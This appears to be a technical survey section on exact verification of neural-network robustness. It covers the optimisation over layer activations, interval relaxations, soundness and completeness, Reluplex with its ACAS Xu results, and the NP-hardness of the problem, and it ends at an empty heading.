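# Exact verification of neural network robustness by optimisation over layer activations

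## Robustness as a minimisation over inputs and layer activations

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in a set, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample. The property they have studied most is robustness, which means that no small change to an input changes a classifier's answer. Given enough time, an exact method always either proves robustness or finds an input on which the classifier goes wrong. Most exact methods turn this into an optimisation problem. They search for the point near the original input where the classifier comes closest to a mistake, and check whether it makes one there.

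A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel brightnesses of an image, computes a score for every class, and outputs the class with the highest score. A feed-forward network computes these scores through a sequence of layers, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes each layer as two steps. In the first, affine step, each unit of the layer, or neuron, adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values to get ẑ. The second step applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation function, to ẑ to get z. The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, z = max(ẑ, 0). A ReLU is active when it passes ẑ on and inactive when it outputs zero, and this state is called its phase. The last layer has no ReLU, so its ẑ values are the scores. Training fixes all the weights before verification begins, and the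 verifier has full access to them.

This formulation also covers several other types of layer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear, as is batch normalisation once training is over. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, reduces to ReLUs through the identity max(a, b) = max(a − b, 0) + b.

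An adversarial example is an input that differs very little from one the network classifies correctly but gets a different answer. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, trace the study of robustness to the discovery of such inputs by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. To define "very little" exactly, one chooses a centre x₀, a norm (a way of measuring distance) and a radius ε. The norm ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x₀. The most common norm in this field measures the largest change to any single coordinate. For an image with brightnesses between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the ball contains every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues also exclude any image in the ball with a brightness below 0 or above 1, since it is not a valid image.

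Choosing the radius ε requires a judgement that no verifier can make. Meng and colleagues warn that robustness within a negligible radius is weak evidence of real robustness, while a very large radius includes inputs so different from the original that a different answer would be reasonable.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. A network classifies an input correctly when all its margins are positive. The worst-case margin is the smallest margin over the ball and over all rivals, and the network is robust at x₀ exactly when this margin is positive. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still uses the same test, requiring every margin to be positive over the set of permitted changes.

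### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The obvious way to examine a classifier is to attack it by searching the ball for an input that it misclassifies. Such an input is a counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in the ball, repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin, and moves back to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

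If the attack finds no counterexample, one may still exist that this search, from these starting points, did not reach. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, cite Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. For example, Tjeng and colleagues mention several defences against adversarial examples that looked successful when published but later failed against a new kind of attack.

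Exact search makes it possible to measure how much an attack misses. Tjeng and colleagues ran both on classifiers for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For one small network, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, an attack using projected gradient descent found 39.22 per cent of test images to be non-robust, while exact search found 48.98 per cent. The attack alone would therefore have wrongly counted almost one test image in ten as robust.

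With a single random start, the attack nearly always succeeded when the nearest counterexample lay close to the original image, but its success rate fell steeply as that distance approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that this is because gradient descent reaches a counterexample only if it starts in the region from which the slopes lead there, and this region is likely to be small when the only counterexamples lie near the edge of the ball. They add that a network trained to have its counterexamples just inside the edge would look robust under this attack even though it was not.

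### The problem in full

Let a network have n hidden layers, with weights Wₖ and constants bₖ in layer k, and let x₀ belong to class y. For a rival class j, the margin is c·zₙ + d, an affine function of the last hidden layer's activations zₙ, where c and d are the output weights and constant of class y minus those of class j. Finding the worst point then means solving the following problem.

```
minimise     c·zₙ + d
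over         x, ẑ₁, z₁, …, ẑₙ, zₙ

subject to   ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε                                (the norm ball)
             ẑₖ = Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ    for k = 1, …, n         (affine steps, with z₀ = x)
             zₖ = max(ẑₖ, 0)      for k = 1, …, n         (ReLUs)
```

The conditions after "subject to" are the constraints, and a point that meets them all is feasible. Salman, Yang and colleagues write the problem in this form in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues use the same constraints in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) but maximise the violation of the property, which reverses all the signs. Bunel and colleagues' formulation differs only in making the margin the single output of a slightly extended network.

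The adversary chooses only x, and the constraints determine all the other variables. Once x is fixed, the first affine equation determines ẑ₁, the first ReLU equation determines z₁, and so on up to layer n. Every x in the ball therefore extends to exactly one feasible point, where the objective equals the network's margin at x. So the minimum over inputs and activations equals the minimum of the margin over the ball. For a network with 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, the problem has 2,784 variables and 2,000 equations, which leaves 784 degrees of freedom, one for each input.

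Using the equations to eliminate all the activations would leave a function of x alone to minimise, but that function could have as many as 2ᴺ linear pieces, one for each combination of the N neurons' phases. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) instead keeps the activations of all layers as variables, gathered into one long vector. Each constraint is then simple. The affine steps are linear equations, which solvers handle easily, and all the difficulty comes from the N separate equations z = max(ẑ, 0), each of which links just two numbers.

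A solver can then deal with the difficult ReLU equations one by one. It can replace each equation with a weaker condition that is easier to handle, or split it into two linear cases, ẑ ≤ 0 with z = 0 and ẑ ≥ 0 with z = ẑ.

Dvijotham and colleagues instead drop the equations and add to the objective, for each equation, a multiplier times the amount by which it fails to hold. These terms are zero whenever the equations hold, so with the sign convention used here, the minimum of the new problem is a lower bound on the true minimum. Without the equations, the layers no longer constrain one another, and the problem splits into pieces that a program can solve separately. The pieces for the ReLUs have one variable each. The program adjusts the multipliers to make the bound as tight as possible.

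Keeping the activations as variables also lets a solver add limits l ≤ ẑ ≤ u for each neuron. Limits that are valid over the ball exclude no true solution, so they leave the exact minimum unchanged, but they make weakened versions of the problem more accurate. Salman and colleagues observe that finding the best limits is the same problem on a smaller scale, with one neuron's ẑ as the objective and the network cut off at that neuron's layer. A large network can have millions of neurons, each with its own subproblem, so fast ways of computing limits are important in the methods that follow.

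### What the sign of the minimum proves

Let p be the minimum of the problem for one rival class. It exists because the network computes a continuous function and the ball is closed and bounded.

Any input x in the ball, together with its activations, is a feasible point, so its margin is at least p. If p is positive, the margin is therefore positive throughout the ball, and the network never predicts the rival class there.

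If p is negative, the minimising point includes an input x that lies in the ball and has margin p. At x, the rival class scores higher than the correct class, so x is a counterexample. The solver returns x along with p, and running the network on x confirms the result.

If p is zero, no input in the ball gives the rival a higher score, but at least one gives it an equal score. Definitions differ on whether this counts as robust. Liu and colleagues require the correct score to be strictly higher, so a tie violates the property, whereas Tjeng and colleagues call an input adversarial only if some rival scores strictly higher. In what follows, a certificate (a proof that the ball contains no counterexample) always requires a strictly positive number.

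Proving that the minimum p is positive does not require computing it exactly. A lower bound q ≤ p is a certificate if q is positive, but if q is zero or negative, the sign of p remains unknown. The margin at any point of the ball is an upper bound on p, so a single negative margin proves that p is negative. A solver can therefore stop as soon as its lower bound rises above zero or it finds a point with a negative margin. Bunel and colleagues note that the exact minimum, when positive, is the amount by which the network satisfies the property.

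### A network with two hidden neurons

A very small network makes all of this concrete. It resembles the toy networks on which Bunel and colleagues and Meng and colleagues illustrate their methods. It has two inputs and one hidden layer of two neurons, so subscripts now number neurons rather than layers:

```
ẑ₁ = x₁ + x₂        z₁ = max(ẑ₁, 0)
ẑ₂ = x₁ − x₂        z₂ = max(ẑ₂, 0)

margin = 2.5 − z₁ − z₂
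```

In a simple example, the correct class has a constant score of 2.5 and its only rival has the score z₁ + z₂. The centre is (0, 0), where the margin is 2.5. Distance is the largest change to either coordinate and ε = 1, so the ball is the square in which both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

The two diagonals of the square are the lines on which ẑ₁ or ẑ₂ is zero. They cut the square into four triangles, and within each triangle both phases are fixed and the margin is linear. Minimising a linear function under linear constraints is linear programming, which solvers handle reliably even with very many variables. If a bounded linear program has a solution, at least one corner of its region attains the minimum, so here checking the corners is enough.

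| Part of the square | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Margin | Minimum | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | active | active | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | the whole edge x₁ = 1 |
| Top | active | inactive | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| Bottom | inactive | active | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| Left | inactive | inactive | 2.5 | 2.5 | everywhere |

The smallest of the four minima is 0.5, which is positive, so the network is robust on this ball. For a general radius ε, the same calculation gives a worst-case margin of 2.5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1.25. The exact robust radius is therefore 1.25. For smaller ε the calculation certifies robustness, at ε = 1.25 the worst case is a tie, and for larger ε a counterexample exists.

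Checking every combination of ReLU phases is a complete method and is convenient for two neurons. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes how, in deeper networks, the first layer's ReLUs divide the input space along flat boundaries and each later layer subdivides every resulting region. The number of patterns to consider can double with each neuron, so the sample network of Meng and colleagues, with four ReLUs, has 16 cases. The problem is NP-complete in general, as the next section explains.

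The example also shows how an attack can fail. When ε = 1.5, the worst-case margin is −0.5 and (1.5, 0) is a counterexample. In the left-hand triangle, both of the network's neurons are inactive and the margin is 2.5 throughout, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent that starts there never moves. Descent that starts inside any of the other three triangles reaches a counterexample. The left-hand triangle makes up a quarter of the square, so a single random start fails one time in four.

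### Interval arithmetic, and what a relaxation loses

Interval arithmetic bounds the margin with the least computation. It passes a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, one layer at a time. The lower limit on a weighted sum comes from multiplying the positive weights by the lower limits of the previous layer's values and the negative weights by their upper limits. The upper limit comes from the opposite pairing. Since a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, applying it to both limits gives the range of z.

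In the example with ε = 1, both inputs range from −1 to 1, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each range from −2 to 2. Then z₁ and z₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is valid, but the true minimum is 0.5, so the bound is too loose to certify robustness.

Every range for ẑ and z in that calculation was exact, but the bound is loose because the last step lets z₁ and z₂ both equal 2. Within the input region, z₁ reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and z₂ only at (1, −1), so no single input gives both values. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each value but ignores that all the values come from the same x. For a general radius ε, the bound is 2.5 − 4ε, which is positive only when ε is below 0.625, half the true robust radius.

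Interval arithmetic works less well for deeper networks. Tjeng and colleagues note that it gives the tightest possible ranges for the first layer's sums, because the inputs can vary independently over a box, but that loose ranges in one layer loosen the ranges in all later layers.

Interval arithmetic is a relaxation, an easier problem that admits every true solution and some false ones. Its minimum therefore cannot be higher than the true minimum, so a positive value is a certificate of robustness. A negative value may come from a false solution, as −1.5 does here, because no input produces z₁ = z₂ = 2. Much of the work on verification aims to find relaxations that admit fewer false solutions with an acceptable amount of computation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* places interval arithmetic among the relaxations that need the least computation.

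Liu and colleagues define two properties of verifiers that follow from this difference, soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if the property being checked holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. A sound and complete verifier that finishes in a finite number of steps always returns the right answer. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. For the small network, it certifies every radius below 0.625 but leaves the question open between 0.625 and 1.25, although the network is robust there. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) counts robust inputs that the verifier treats as non-robust as false negatives. Enumerating the phases leaves none of these cases undecided.

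In practice, complete and incomplete verifiers differ less sharply, because complete verifiers run under time limits. Tjeng and colleagues remark that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of its queries. With more time it may resolve more of them, whereas an incomplete verifier that has returned −1.5 will return −1.5 again if rerun.

Both kinds are meant to give deterministic certificates. Randomised smoothing, another well-known way to certify a classifier, gives certificates that hold with high probability and lies outside the formulation used here.

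### Several rival classes

Most classifiers have more than two classes, and each rival class has its own margin. Dvijotham and colleagues handle this directly by solving one minimisation problem per rival, changing only c and d in the objective and keeping the constraints the same. The network is robust if all the minima are positive, and a single negative minimum shows that it is not. For a ten-class problem such as MNIST, this means nine minimisations per image. Often some rivals are so far behind that a quickly computed bound is enough to rule them out.

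Alternatively, one can solve a single problem that minimises the smallest of the margins m₁, m₂ and so on. Bunel and colleagues compute this smallest margin within the network, using the identity min(m₁, m₂) = −max(−m₁, −m₂). The maximum is a max-pooling unit, which can be converted into affine steps and a ReLU as described above. The extended network has one output, and its minimum over the ball is the worst-case margin over all rivals. This puts every property into one format and allows a single search to cover all the classes, but it adds non-linear units and does not make the problem easier to solve. Bunel and colleagues state explicitly that the gain is in formalism.

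### The nearest counterexample

So far the radius has been given and the margin unknown. The companion problem exchanges them and looks for the smallest change that defeats the classifier:

```
minimise     ‖x − x₀‖
subject to   the same affine and ReLU constraints
             c·zₙ + d ≤ 0
```

The minimum of this problem is the robust radius, which Tjeng and colleagues call the minimum adversarial distortion and Liu and colleagues the maximum allowable disturbance. With several rivals, the robust radius is the smallest of their minima. The last constraint uses "≤ 0" rather than "< 0" because the set of points with a strictly negative margin excludes its boundary, so it might have no nearest point. In the small example, (1.25, 0) is a nearest point with z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2.5, and the minimum is 1.25.

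The two problems give the same information. A larger ball contains every smaller ball with the same centre, so the worst-case margin cannot rise as ε grows, and it is positive exactly when ε is below the robust radius. A verifier for fixed radii can therefore find the robust radius by repeated halving, as Tjeng and colleagues note. In the example, interval arithmetic certifies radii just below 0.625, and (1.5, 0) is a counterexample at radius 1.5. Ten rounds of testing the midpoint of that range and keeping the half in which the verdict changes reduce its width from 0.875 to less than 0.001. An incomplete verifier still finds a safe radius this way, but that radius may be far too small.

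Solving for the distance gives more information about each input, and the average distance over a test set is one measure of robustness. Solving with a fixed radius gives only a yes or no for each input, but is usually quicker. The share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly throughout their balls is its robust accuracy. Most of the results in later sections use a fixed radius.

### What the norm does to the constraints

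Three norms account for nearly all published results. They describe balls of different shapes and have different consequences for the solver.

With the largest-change norm, the ball is a box, and the constraint ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε becomes two linear inequalities per coordinate. A limit on the sum of the absolute changes can also be written linearly, by adding a variable for each coordinate, requiring it to be at least as large as the change in either direction, and limiting the total of these variables to ε. Liu and colleagues say the two norms are so common in verification because of this linearity. Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, gives a quadratic constraint. In the nearest-counterexample problem, the squares move to the objective, and Tjeng and colleagues then need a solver for quadratic rather than linear programs with integer variables. None of the three norms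 requires additional integer variables.

A limit on how many coordinates may change, by contrast, is itself combinatorial. Dvijotham and colleagues can still handle it, because their method requires only a fast way to maximise a linear function over the permitted inputs.

Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. If every one of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image changes by 0.1, the largest change is 0.1, the Euclidean distance is 2.8 and the sum of changes is 78.4.

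For a classifier without hidden layers, the minimum can be computed without a search. If the margin is the linear function a·x + d, its minimum over the ball is a·x₀ + d − ε‖a‖*, where ‖a‖* depends on the norm that defines the ball. It is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a for the largest-change norm, the Euclidean length of a for Euclidean distance, and the largest absolute value of the entries for the sum of absolute changes. Dvijotham and colleagues cite the Euclidean case as the starting point of earlier certification methods. The formula also applies to the first hidden layer of any network, because its sums ẑ are still linear in x.

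In the small example, the choice of norm changes the radius a relaxation can certify, even though the true robust radius stays the same. That radius is 1.25 in all three norms, because (1.25, 0) is a nearest counterexample in each. The formula above limits ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ to ±2ε for the largest-change norm, to about ±1.41ε for Euclidean distance and to ±ε for the sum of changes. From these limits, interval arithmetic certifies radii up to 0.625, about 0.88 and 1.25 respectively. The last bound happens to be exact, since z₁ and z₂ both reach their upper limit ε at the same point (ε, 0).

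### One input, one ball, one property

Each certificate applies to only one input, because the centre x₀ enters the constraints. *Cascading Robustness Verification* therefore solves the problem anew for every input in a dataset. For MNIST, with 10,000 test images and nine rival classes per image, verifying one network at one radius takes up to 90,000 minimisations. The certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which the verifier finds a proof. It cannot exceed the robust accuracy, and the two are equal only if the verifier leaves no robust input undecided.

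The norm and radius also determine which changes a proof covers. A proof for changes of at most 0.1 per pixel does not cover rotating the image by a few degrees, which can alter many pixels by much more. According to Tjeng and colleagues, how to define a set of changes that matches what people perceive as the same image is an open research question. Their verifier could work with other sets, provided these are unions of regions with flat sides.

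The choice of c and d defines the property. With a different choice, the same problem can establish that an output rises whenever a certain input does, or that a controller never issues a certain command in a given range of situations. Each property requires determining the sign of a separate minimum. In all of these cases, the verifier does not check whether the network's answer at x₀ is correct. If y is that answer rather than the true label, a positive minimum certifies that the network gives y throughout the ball, even where y is wrong.

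## Up to 2017: satisfiability solvers and the proof that the problem is hard

The first attempts to solve this problem exactly borrowed tools that engineers use to check hardware and software. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) studied networks with smooth S-shaped activation functions rather than ReLUs. They replaced each network with an abstraction, a set of linear constraints joined by "and" and "or", such that the network is safe whenever the abstraction is. If a solver found a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they refined the abstraction and tried again.

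This approach handled only very small networks. Tacchella (2011) compared the leading solvers in *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* and concluded that the encodings were too hard for them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Reluplex* that earlier dedicated tools could handle at most a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, gave up certificates so that they could handle realistic networks. They wrote down the exact nearest-counterexample problem, with a variable for every activation and an either-or condition for every ReLU, but judged it intractable. They therefore ran the network on the original image x₀, recorded the phase of every ReLU (active or inactive), and searched only the region where all the phases stay the same. The network is linear there, so a linear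 program can find the region's nearest counterexample. This took about 1.5 seconds per image on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST.

Any counterexample found this way is genuine. But the search covers only part of the ball, so the distance it returns may be larger than the robust radius, though never smaller, and finding no counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. A relaxation has the opposite fault, because it searches too large a set. The two-neuron example from the previous section shows how large the error can be. At its centre (0, 0), ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are both zero, so each neuron can be set to either phase. If both are set to active, the linear program finds the true nearest counterexample at distance 1.25. If both are set to inactive, the margin is 2.5 throughout the region, so the program finds no counterexample at any distance.

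The method worked well as an attack. For changes of up to 20 on the 0–255 brightness scale, Bastani and colleagues found counterexamples for 7.15 per cent of MNIST test images, against 1.32 per cent with an earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues. They then retrained the network for two rounds on counterexamples from the earlier attack. The network mostly learned to resist that particular attack, whose success rate fell to 0.99 per cent, while the rate for their own method fell only to 6.97 per cent.

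### Satisfiability modulo theories

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula whose variables are true or false and looks for values that make the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. The solver guesses the value of one variable, works out which other values the clauses now force, and backtracks when a clause can no longer hold. After a conflict, it can add a new clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it.

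In satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the conditions can be statements from another branch of mathematics, such as linear inequalities over the real numbers. The SAT solver selects which inequalities should hold, and a second program, the theory solver, checks whether they can all hold at once. To verify robustness, the combined solver searches for a point in the ball whose margin is zero or negative, and a proof that no such point exists is a certificate of robustness.

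General SMT solvers have no built-in support for ReLUs, so the user must encode each one as a choice between its two linear pieces. In the worst case, the solver then checks every combination of pieces, solving an ordinary linear problem for each. Katz and colleagues report that this worst case also occurs in practice, which limits the encoding to very small networks.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex (the name combines ReLU and simplex) postpones these choices for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and uses only the part that searches for a point satisfying all the constraints.

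The simplex method gives every variable a current value, a lower limit and an upper limit. It stores the linear equations in a tableau, in which each equation expresses one "basic" variable in terms of the "non-basic" ones. The current values always satisfy the equations but may lie outside their limits. If a non-basic variable is outside its limits, the algorithm performs an update, moving the variable back inside and recalculating the basic variables. The algorithm cannot change a basic variable directly, so it first solves that variable's equation for a non-basic variable that can still move within its limits. This step, called a pivot, swaps the roles of the two variables, and an update follows. If no variable in the equation can move in the required direction, the equation cannot hold within the limits, and the problem has no solution.

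Katz and colleagues keep ẑ and z as separate variables for each ReLU. The tableau holds the affine steps but not the condition z = max(ẑ, 0), which Reluplex keeps in a separate list. The search can therefore pass through points where z and ẑ disagree, just as simplex passes through points outside the limits. It proceeds as follows:

1. Bring every variable within its limits by pivots and updates.
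2. Pick a ReLU whose two values disagree, and either set z to max(ẑ, 0) or set ẑ to z. If the variable to be changed is basic, pivot first.
3. Return to step 1, because the repair may have pushed other variables outside their limits.
4. If the same ReLU has needed repair too many times, split the problem in two, one part with ẑ ≤ 0 and the other with ẑ ≥ 0.
5. Stop with a solution when all limits and all ReLUs hold, or report that none exists when every part has failed.

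The experiments used a threshold of five repairs in step 4. Each split fixes one ReLU's phase for the rest of that branch, so a branch can't have more splits than there are ReLUs. With a standard rule for choosing pivots, the search always ends. The splitting makes Reluplex a form of branch and bound, which a later section describes.

Two additions avoid many splits. The first applies interval arithmetic to the tableau's equations to tighten the limits on variables, which can settle a ReLU's phase without a split. In the experiments, splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs often settled all the others. The second traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it. If the solver has made eight nested splits and the fifth leads to a contradiction, it can immediately undo the sixth, seventh and eighth along with it.

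Most SMT solvers use exact fractions, but Reluplex may need millions of pivots, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic, which is faster. Their program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. They say these checks raise confidence in the answers but do not guarantee soundness.

### A run on two neurons

Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

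```
ẑ₁ = x        z₁ = max(ẑ₁, 0)
ẑ₂ = −x       z₂ = max(ẑ₂, 0)
y = z₁ + z₂
```

The output is |x|, which equals x for the inputs considered here. The query asks for an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Each equation gets an auxiliary variable that measures its error, with both limits set to zero:

```
a₁ = ẑ₁ − x        a₂ = ẑ₂ + x        a₃ = y − z₁ − z₂
```

All values start at zero, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the basic variables.

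| Step | x | ẑ₁ | z₁ | ẑ₂ | z₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is not 0 |
| Pivot a₃ with z₁, reset a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | z₁ ≠ max(ẑ₁, 0) |
| Repair ReLU 1 by updating ẑ₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ is not 0 |
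| Pivot a₁ with x, reset a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ is not 0 |
| Pivot a₂ with ẑ₂, reset a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

The search worked backwards from the required output to an input, x = 0.5, that produces it. It repaired one violated ReLU once and never split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft hardware, and were considering replacing it with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLUs. The five inputs describe the relative position, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. The five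 outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

The ten main properties cover whole boxes of flight situations rather than small balls around single inputs:

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 h for the 41 |
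| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 h |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 h |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 h |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 h |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 h |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
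| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 h |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 h |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 h |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault. The network's output differed from the table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the property was stricter than the engineers needed.

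The networks have 300 ReLUs each, but the longest chain of nested splits, averaged over the networks for each property, was never above 69. Property 1 still took more than 1.5 million splits in total.

The robustness tests used five arbitrary inputs to one network, with distance measured by the largest change. Times for three of them, in seconds, show how the work grows with the radius:

| Radius | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 |
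|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | robust, 57 | robust, 1 | robust, 6 |
| 0.025 | robust, 609 | robust, 53 | robust, 221 |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 | robust, 99 | robust, 1,331 |
| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 | robust, 436 | robust, 4,344 |
| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 | robust, 863 | robust, 14,560 |

Input 2 was also robust at all five radii, and the robust radius of input 4 lay between 0.025 and 0.05. For input 5, increasing the radius tenfold made the proof take more than 2,000 times as long. Finding a counterexample usually took less time than the hardest proofs, since the solver can stop at the first one but has to rule out every possible counterexample to prove robustness.

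Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, by encoding two copies of the network with nearby inputs and checking whether their outputs could differ by more than a set amount. This method doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and it worked only on small networks.

They compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser for linear and integer programs, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five.

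Three things make this comparison less conclusive. All eight queries had solutions, so none tested how quickly the solvers could prove that no solution exists. The SMT solvers computed with exact fractions, while Reluplex did not. Gurobi was given an encoding with a "very large" constant in place of valid limits on each neuron, and the quality of those limits turned out to matter a great deal.

### Why the problem is hard

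Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time method for solving any one of them would give such a method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

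Showing that the problem is in NP is the easy half of the proof. One can check a counterexample by running the network, or specify the phase of each ReLU and solve a linear program to find the counterexample.

For the other half, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula has k variables that are true or false and n clauses. Each clause requires at least one of three literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The network has one input xⱼ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it computes a negation as 1 − xⱼ. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

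```
1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)
```

which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The ReLU stops a clause with two or three true literals from counting more than once. The sum over all clauses is n exactly when the whole formula is true, so a verifier that can tell whether the output n is possible has solved 3-SAT.

The inputs may also take values between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as true, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues therefore add ReLUs meant to force every input close to 0 or 1, but the condition they print also admits x = ½. Requiring max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x) to equal 1 would force each input to 0 or 1, because the sum equals |2x − 1|, which for x between 0 and 1 reaches 1 only at the two ends.

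With this repair, the whole construction fits into a single function with one hidden layer:

```
F(x) =   sum over clauses of     max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)
       + sum over variables of   1 − max(0, 2xⱼ − 1) − max(0, 1 − 2xⱼ)
```

Neither sum can be negative, and F is zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. If no assignment satisfies the formula, F is at least 1 everywhere. Let tⱼ be the distance from xⱼ to the nearer of 0 and 1, so that the second sum is twice the total of all the tⱼ. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that makes at least one clause false. At x, the literals of that clause add up to at most the sum of the tⱼ for its three variables, so the clause contributes at least 1 minus that sum. The second sum is at least as large as the amount subtracted, so F is at least 1.

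Now let the margin be F − ½, and consider all inputs within ½ of (½, …, ½) in the largest-change norm. The worst-case margin is −½ if the formula can be satisfied and at least ½ if it cannot. So determining the sign of the worst-case margin is hard even for networks with one hidden layer, and so is computing its value to within any fixed error smaller than ½.

In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and very simple properties. Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that approximating the robust radius is also hard when distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the input. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true radius, where n is the number of neurons.

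The number of inputs also limits how many combinations of phases can occur. The flat boundaries along which the N neurons of a layer change phase divide a space of d dimensions into at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d) regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N neurons. With 50 neurons and five inputs, that is about 2.4 million regions rather than 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵). Even if every later layer subdivides all the regions, six layers of 50 neurons produce at most about 10³⁸ regions, which is far fewer than the 10⁹⁰ combinations of 300 phases but still too many to enumerate. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the count grows only as a power of the number of neurons per layer. This limit helps with an aircraft controller that has five inputs, but hardly at all with an image of 784 pixels.

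### What hardness means for trained networks

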